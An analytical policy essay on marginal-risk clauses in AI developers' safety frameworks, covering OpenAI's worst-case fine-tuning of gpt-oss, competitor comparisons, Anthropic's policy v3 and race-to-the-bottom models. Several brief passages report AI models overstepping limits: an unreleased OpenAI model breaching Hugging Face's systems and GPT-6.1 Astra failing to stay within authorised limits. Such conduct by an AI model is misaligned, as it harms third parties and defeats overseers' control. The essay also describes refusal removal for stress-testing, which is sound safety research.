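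They imagined an attacker who had good engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with no loss of general ability. Then they trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High.

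| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

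SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. It still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from poor time management and poor use of tools, which training on hacking doesn't fix.

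OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On marginal risk, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

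OpenAI began the study with R1-0528 as the main comparison, and SecureBio tested only against that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI added them. According to the model card, these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the state of the art. A few weeks earlier, the same test would have shown gpt-oss further ahead of existing open models. The finding on absolute risk did not depend on other developers' releases, which is a good reason to have required it as well.

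That absolute finding, however, depends heavily on one benchmark. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. It fell short only on the test of errors in published lab procedures. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't tell how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was.

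METR's review was narrow because OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. OpenAI says that it asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the tests because the fine-tuning took so many resources. That is understandable, but it leaves the central result without independent replication.

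Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were small and their tools basic, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They measured marginal risk only by test scores, and admit that ease of use could matter too, which is the switching condition again. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are several times its size. Some people who can't run those two can run gpt-oss, so it gives them a new capability even if it is only as good as the best model already available. Wallace and colleagues also tested models one at a time, so their results can't rule out the combinations that Jones and colleagues found.

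OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but tested the rival models mostly as their developers had released them. This makes the marginal finding more credible, because with equal treatment the rivals would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have added even less. It also leaves a serious gap in the evidence on absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues write that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach High without any one of them being a clear step up. But they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every rival, so their study showed that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than models anyone could already download, without showing how dangerous those models were.

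## What written policies allow when a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI decided to release the gpt-oss weights partly because it found that the model added little to what people could already download. How far a developer may rely on such a finding depends on its safety framework. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen published frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained why.

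Under some frameworks, developers consider rivals' models when rating how dangerous their own model is, so a rival's release can lower the rating. Under others, the rating doesn't change, and the comparison affects only how the developer responds to the risk. Outsiders can judge a reduction in safeguards more easily if the developer still admits that the model is dangerous.

| Developer and date of text | What a comparison with rivals can change | Must the developer announce it? |
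|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | Not under the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | Not under the clause |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly whether a model reaches a threshold | Not under the clause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The level of security against theft | Not under the clause |
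| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards that a High or Critical model needs | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to go ahead although the risk from AI is high | Yes, in its Risk Reports |

### Comparisons that affect the risk rating

A model meets Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on the company's list. An appendix explains that this means the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, neither of the two unprotected models in the earlier example would meet the threshold, because attackers who lost one could use the other. The test could also miss a model that makes an attack much more likely without being essential to it. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test, so the company may well read it less literally.

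Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Suppose novices complete 10% of a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 35% with the best open-weight model and 40% with Microsoft's new model. The new model improves on the search engine by 30 percentage points but on the open-weight model by only 5. This comparison is one part of a broader assessment, and Microsoft does not say how much weight it gives the comparison. But Microsoft uses that assessment to decide whether the model has a dangerous capability at all, so a new open-weight release could lower the rating of a Microsoft model that hasn't changed.

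Amazon asks whether a model gives attackers material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". "Existing tools" could mean only search engines and the like, in which case the relevant figure in the example is 30 points, or it could include open-weight models, in which case the figure is 5.

### Google DeepMind and protections that others must share

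In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. The newer text says certain mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. This is an argument for common rules and does not itself permit Google DeepMind to drop any safeguards.

The passage on security goes further by allowing Google DeepMind to adjust its recommended level of protection against theft if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. The company may also do so if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

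A rival's weaker safeguards are a better reason to relax protections against theft than protections against misuse. Nobody needs to steal a model if an equally good one is free to download, and strong security is expensive. But this holds only if the two models are equal in every dangerous area. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 in mathematics while its ability in biology was unknown, so a thief might still have had good reason to steal o1. The policy wording also seems to cover closed models with poor security, but these are a much weaker reason to relax, because a thief would still have to steal them.

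### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk. It applies when another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI recognises there that such a model could significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm. It may then adjust the safeguards that it requires in that capability area, but only if it

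- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose they stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could go down to 25% and still be more protective. If the rival is an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove, stopping 1% would be enough. The main limit is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase. The public acknowledgement at least lets outsiders dispute that decision.

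Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a one-sentence version of the clause, in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause is considerably stricter because it includes the four conditions missing from that sentence, but it still lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a competitor's conduct.

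OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, and it suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in large part date back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That gives some idea of how much computing power a company could save by matching a rival that does without such monitoring.

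The April 2025 framework stayed in use after the announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra* to rate Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI (2026), a May document explaining how the company meets Californian and European rules, also treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The rewrite could tighten, loosen or drop the marginal-risk clause.

### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

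Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The only exception linked to competitors was for an "extreme emergency". One example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

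Exceptions were part of the idea from the start. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and promote such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that METR suggested an exception for careful developers whose rivals rushed ahead. To use it, a developer would first have to exhaust other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

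In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a much broader footnote. Anthropic needed only to find that another developer had passed, or would imminently pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

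This footnote, which Anthropic kept in its May 2025 revision, was looser than OpenAI's clause. It did not commit Anthropic to staying more protective than the rival or to rigorously confirming the facts, and Anthropic could invoke it based on a forecast that a rival would soon pass the threshold.

### Anthropic's version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved the discussion of rivals from a footnote to the introduction. The company now argues that it faces a collective action problem, in which no developer can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together, because the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to make its models safer while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do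 safety research and benefit the public, so the world could end up less safe.

The argument depends almost entirely on that last step, which assumes that the good a careful company does by staying at the frontier outweighs the harm its models do. The policy gives no estimate of either. A company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals will easily accept this assumption.

Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists who can now develop a novel biological weapon, Anthropic promises at least its existing ASL-3 protections, which consist of filters, access controls and security measures. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger protections, so that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model.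 This would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since February, and the current version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July. A footnote to the biological threshold gives an example of the baseline, asking whether a team would have needed a specialist in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against this baseline, a rival's release cannot make Anthropic's model seem less dangerous. Anthropic compares itself with rivals later, when it decides whether to go ahead.

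Anthropic must explain such decisions in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, a report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little risk beyond that from other developers' models. It would therefore not be enough for a report to state that a model adds nothing to what is already available.

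Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. The report must then cover

1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
2. how this comparison affected the risk assessment;
3. what benefits there are in keeping its models available or developing better ones;
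4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic decides whether these checks apply by judging whether the risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals played a major or minor role. None of the four analyses has to reach a particular result. An outside review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

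### What Anthropic promises in response to competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
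| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

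The third promise applies to models of any capability. Like the second, it makes a rival's conduct a reason to become stricter, which none of the other companies' clauses does.

The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic does not promise to delay. It must still keep its ASL-3 protections and write its Risk Reports, and an April 2026 revision clarified that it may consider pausing in other situations too. But one competitor with weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, because that promise requires strong evidence about all competitors.

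Uncertainty about a rival's safeguards, such as when a closed rival keeps them secret, also favours the weaker obligation. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. It must match competitors' safety only if it has strong evidence that they are safe. To rely on their lack of safety, it must report what it knows about them, but the policy sets no standard of proof.

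### The dispute over version 3

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the change for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the footnote already made all the old commitments conditional. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker commitments and will add to them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The company weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not weaken any already in place.

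They mainly worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted governments to act. That is unlikely to happen if Anthropic reports high risk but justifies the release. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

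On balance they still came to prefer the new policy. If Anthropic had retained and honoured the commitment, it would have fallen behind. If it had retained the commitment but relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They think it is better for a company to say openly that it will not pause alone than to retain a promise it won't honour.

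Karnofsky defends the change more strongly. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral judge, although he says his views are his own. He describes feeling great pressure inside the company to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because acknowledging those capabilities would have required a pause under the old policy. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

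Karnofsky also argues that a pause would not have worked as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone". He thinks a company that paused during that time would look alarmist, and that some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity.

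This is a good objection to a rule that forces a company to pause as soon as it can't rule out danger, but a weaker one to keeping some binding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest several that would burden companies little, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for every model above a certain capability level. Karnofsky answers that commitments about the future are hard to get right, and he would rather have companies compete on the quality of their published reports.

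He also doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, Free Press Journal reported. This shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, but it doesn't refute him, because the delays were fairly short and followed a serious incident.

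Other critics think Anthropic broke a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to a LessWrong discussion of that piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, commented that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. This is a substantial concession because outsiders had only that impression to rely on.

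Williams and Freund base another objection on Anthropic's own argument. If this is a collective action problem that only regulation can solve, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for strong rules than it seems to be. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies, but he thinks the political will is lacking and the companies have to plan around that.

### What the EU Code of Practice permits

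The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats theft differently from misuse. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. An equally capable model is not exempt, so this is stricter than Google DeepMind's clause, which requires only that the capabilities are not meaningfully different.

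Commitment 5, which covers safeguards against misuse and other unsafe behaviour, contains no such exemption. The Code lets signatories go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks "stemming from the model" to be acceptable. A developer could argue that a risk does not stem from its model if a rival's model would cause it anyway. A regulator could reply that an attack carried out with the developer's model stems from that model, whatever else the attacker might have used. Williams and colleagues think the Code probably permits comparison with open models for security, but find it less clear whether it does so for safety.

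The Code also lets a company compare a new model with one already on the market, mainly to avoid repeating tests. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would make it riskier, the company does not have to use independent outside evaluators.

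A rival's unprotected model would be a poor candidate for comparison, because the company would have to believe that the model's risks are acceptable. Like the European transport principle GAMAB, the rule compares a new product with one that is safe enough. It reduces only the amount of testing, not the standard for safeguards.

### Whether a developer could apply these clauses reliably

To lower its safeguards because of a rival without making the world more dangerous, a developer has to get three judgements right. Williams and colleagues set them out as steps:

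1. The rival's model has passed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards are not equivalent.
3. Weaker safeguards on the developer's own model would not meaningfully increase total risk.

The first step is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that requires them. It knows much less about other companies' models, and their published scores may be inflated or come from different tests. An error could lead a developer to lower its safeguards in response to a rival model that was never dangerous.

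In the second step, a company risks underestimating its rival's safeguards, because some are kept secret and others leave no visible trace in the model's answers. The rival may also achieve the same result by a different method. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure even how well their own safeguards work.

The third step depends on GovAI's conditions about attackers, which are often not met, and on how large an increase in risk a developer will accept. Anthropic referred to a "small" increase in its old footnote and OpenAI refers to a meaningful one in its clause, but neither company gave a number. A one-percentage-point increase could seem small compared with a total risk of 5% but large compared with a risk of 1% without AI.

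The chance of a mistake grows across the three steps. If a developer is 80% sure of each judgement and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. At 90% each, it is 73%. Competitive pressure could make this worse by pushing all three judgements in the same direction.

The steps are easier to apply to some rivals than to others. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and the second step is then almost trivial because users can usually remove the refusals. The first step still takes work, and OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every competitor of gpt-oss. A closed model's filters make its capabilities harder to measure, and outsiders cannot test models that a rival uses only internally. Developers can help by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A clause limited to open-weight rivals would therefore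 be easier to apply than the existing clauses, but the third step would still require judgement.

None of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues surveyed explains how the company would carry out these steps. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously comes closest, but it does not specify the tests, the evaluator or the degree of certainty required. Karnofsky has a similar doubt about Anthropic's promises in Appendix A, because it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even their models' capabilities. He expects those promises to do little good or harm as written.

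### Whether any developer has used one

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a marginal-risk clause to lower its safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge doing so. When it rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it said the model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, having to choose between pausing alone and keeping up with less careful rivals, "has not yet arisen".

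For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the lack of an announcement is very weak evidence that rivals' releases have had no effect. All three compare a model with other models when they rate it, so a rival's release could lower the rating without anyone declaring an exception. An outsider would see only that the model had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic rewrote its policy without ever having used the footnote. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the exception, but thought this would teach competitors that they could drop commitments as soon as it was inconvenient to keep them. The new policy therefore shows that rivals affected Anthropic's commitments, although Anthropic never had to name a competitor or show that the competitor's safeguards were weaker.

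## How parity can become a reason to relax

No developer has publicly used a marginal-risk clause to lower its safeguards, so the fear that such clauses will weaken protection across the industry is still a prediction. Williams and colleagues describe two ways it could come true. In a "race to the bottom", one developer drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In a "boiling frog" scenario, each developer accepts a small increase in risk and nobody notices the total increase. The researchers think either could happen even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly.

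### A sudden fall or a gradual rise

Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users, and each blocks 95% of dangerous requests. One then weakens its filters and blocks only 20%, which raises the overall share of dangerous requests that get through from 5% to 20%. If the other four treat that company as the standard and cut their own blocking to 25%, the share rises to 76%, even though they still block more than the first company does. Their cuts add risk because many attackers stay with the model they know, and accidents can happen to users of every model.

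*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, players could move one step forward safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice paid more but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. After an opponent had chosen the unsafe option, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although this effect was weaker and depended on the statistical model.

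Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. In the experiment, a setback affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about companies, though it is consistent with the sudden route.

In the gradual route, each release raises total risk by a small percentage of whatever the risk was just before it. If each adds 5%, then

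total risk after k releases = starting risk × 1.05^k

After ten releases, the total is 63% higher (1.05^10 = 1.63). Six developers with two releases a year each would make ten releases in less than a year, and no release would have been more than 5% worse than what was already available.

A 5% step is also too small for most tests to detect. If 40% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with existing models and 42% complete it with a new one, a trial would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer that reports no measurable increase in risk may well have taken one of these steps.

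The calculation assumes that every release adds some risk. Companies compete by making each model more capable than the last, so steady small additions are more likely than a long series of equally capable models. In such a series, the models after the first might add very little, and total risk would then level off.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the gradual route "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body, and its members at the time were the same six companies whose frameworks refer to competitors' models. The paper compares a static baseline, fixed at one date such as 2023, with a moving baseline that includes whatever is available today.

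With a static baseline and a limit of 5%, the first release in the example would use up the whole allowance and the second would fail. With a moving baseline, all ten would pass. The Forum adds that an irresponsible company can shift a moving baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model.

It also lists three problems with static baselines. They leave out changes unrelated to AI, they could hold back a careful developer while others carry on, and companies may not be able to sustain them without common standards. The first problem is fairly simple to solve by holding only the AI constant. A developer can ask what today's attackers, facing today's defences, could do with the models of 2023. A war that creates more attackers or a vaccine that makes a pathogen less dangerous would then still affect the rating, but a rival's new model would not.

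The other two problems concern what a developer does about a high rating, so they don't justify changing the rating. A company can admit that the risk is high by the standards of 2023 and still argue for going ahead, as Anthropic's current policy allows.

The Forum suggests a possible compromise in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a single company from falling below the rest, but the baseline could still drop. In the five-developer example, the first company's cut lowers the average share of requests blocked from 95% to 80%. If the other four then move down to that average, the new average is 68%. Repeating this brings the other four closer to the first company's 20%.

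### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition can reduce safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

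A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e). The runner-up won't challenge the leader as long as

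s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity e = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. At exact parity the leader takes no precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same leads give twice as much safety, up to the same maximum.

The leader can do this calculation only because it knows its lead. If no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level that makes sense on average, which is μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

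| Conditions | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less, high enmity (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. But more information isn't always worse. In the last row, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. More competitors also increase the risk when capabilities are public. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row becomes 67%.

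### Which assumptions matter for a parity indicator

A parity indicator provides roughly the kind of public information that is often dangerous in this model. Whether it would also be dangerous in practice depends on several assumptions.

In the model, only the developer that finishes first wins the prize, so what matters is a developer's lead over its closest competitor. For a leading closed developer, that competitor is probably another closed developer. Its lead over open-weight models is a separate measure, since it could be six months ahead of all of them and still be level with its closest competitor.

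For the theoretical model to apply, cutting safety must also make a team faster. This is realistic for testing, because a company that tests for 30 days instead of 90 can release its AI system two months earlier. It is less realistic for filters on a finished system, which cost money but cause little delay. The theoretical model is therefore a better guide to the pressure to cut testing than to the pressure to cut filters.

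The teams in the model choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to each other later. Dropping this assumption nearly reverses the conclusion about information. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If each firm can see the other's progress, it can threaten to race as soon as the other does, and this threat can sustain mutual restraint. A firm gains more from breaking this restraint if progress stays hidden until release, because it can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

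Measuring parity could be harmful if a leading developer uses it to work out how little safety it can get away with, but useful if competitors use it to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace.

The effect of parity also depends on whether it is temporary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an extreme case in which every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so developers slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the danger is greatest when two teams are level, because either could still pull ahead. Today's open-weight releases don't create Gan's extreme case because, as he points out, they arrive late and companies keep some of their research private.

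### The case for relaxing

Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. For example, a company's hacking filters might turn away 1,000 requests from attackers and 20,000 from security staff every month. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared and 95% of the attackers could use it just as easily, the filters would prevent only 50 attempts a month but still obstruct 20,000 legitimate requests. Williams and colleagues accept that it is reasonable for a company to ask why it should pay for measures that hardly make the world safer.

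This argument has some merit, particularly for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. But the burden on legitimate users could justify a narrower change, such as exempting verified security staff from the filters. The argument also depends on attackers being able to switch models easily, and it doesn't apply to accidents or loss of control.

Biosecurity offers a precedent for this kind of marginal reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may be considered fairly low. Williams and colleagues note, however, that these laboratories are strictly regulated. This makes it safer to consider small additions in isolation, because someone else is monitoring the total risk.

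Parity may also not last long enough to justify dismantling a company's safeguards. If open-weight models take five months to catch up with each model and the company releases a better one every four months, open-weight models will match its older models but never its newest. The company might reasonably relax the safeguards on an older model, but it would still need them for the next one.

The most ambitious argument, made in Anthropic's policy, is about influence: a careful developer that falls behind leaves less careful companies to set the pace. Economic models give this some support. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that temporarily slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. Gan finds that if one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the benefit.

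Both results concern the speed of research, but a company can often keep its filters without slowing its research. Williams and colleagues add that strong safeguards can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its reputation after an incident. If three developers each believe they are the most careful, all three may weaken their safeguards to stay ahead, and none will gain influence over the others.

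### The pauses of 2026

Several events in 2026 seem to contradict the prediction that competition erodes safety. OpenAI paused training in August, after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

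Not all rivals waited while OpenAI and Anthropic paused. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The pauses still count against a strict reading of Armstrong and colleagues' model. If companies behaved exactly like the teams in that model, two developers so close to each other would probably not have paused anything voluntarily.

These pauses are still a poor test of whether parity makes developers relax. OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of its own models, and a competitor's weak filters do not excuse a model that breaks into other companies' systems. A company that carried on after such an incident would also have risked lawsuits and new regulation. The August pause lasted only two weeks, about 15% of the 93 days by which open-weight models trailed in December on Raschka's index, although OpenAI's lead over its closest competitors was probably shorter than 93 days.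 Companies also tend to announce their pauses, but outsiders rarely find out when a company shortens its testing, for example from 90 days to 60.

Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the events better. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race. When it is high enough, racing by every firm is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival always races does better by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The Hugging Face breach may have convinced companies that the risk was higher than they had thought, which could explain why they paused without agreeing to stay paused. But the episode can't confirm this, because nobody measured how much risk the companies perceived before and after it.

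In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

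Amodei's call is consistent with the theory, since a company that could slow down on its own without losing much would have less need to persuade others. Anyone who publicly supports the call also gives up very little until somebody agrees to a limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from going faster.

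In Gan's example, three racing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures are not forecasts, because he took the 18 months from an existing scenario and adjusted the model so that competition would produce it. If the scenario is roughly right, though, the difference suggests that a few weeks' pause by one company would achieve little.

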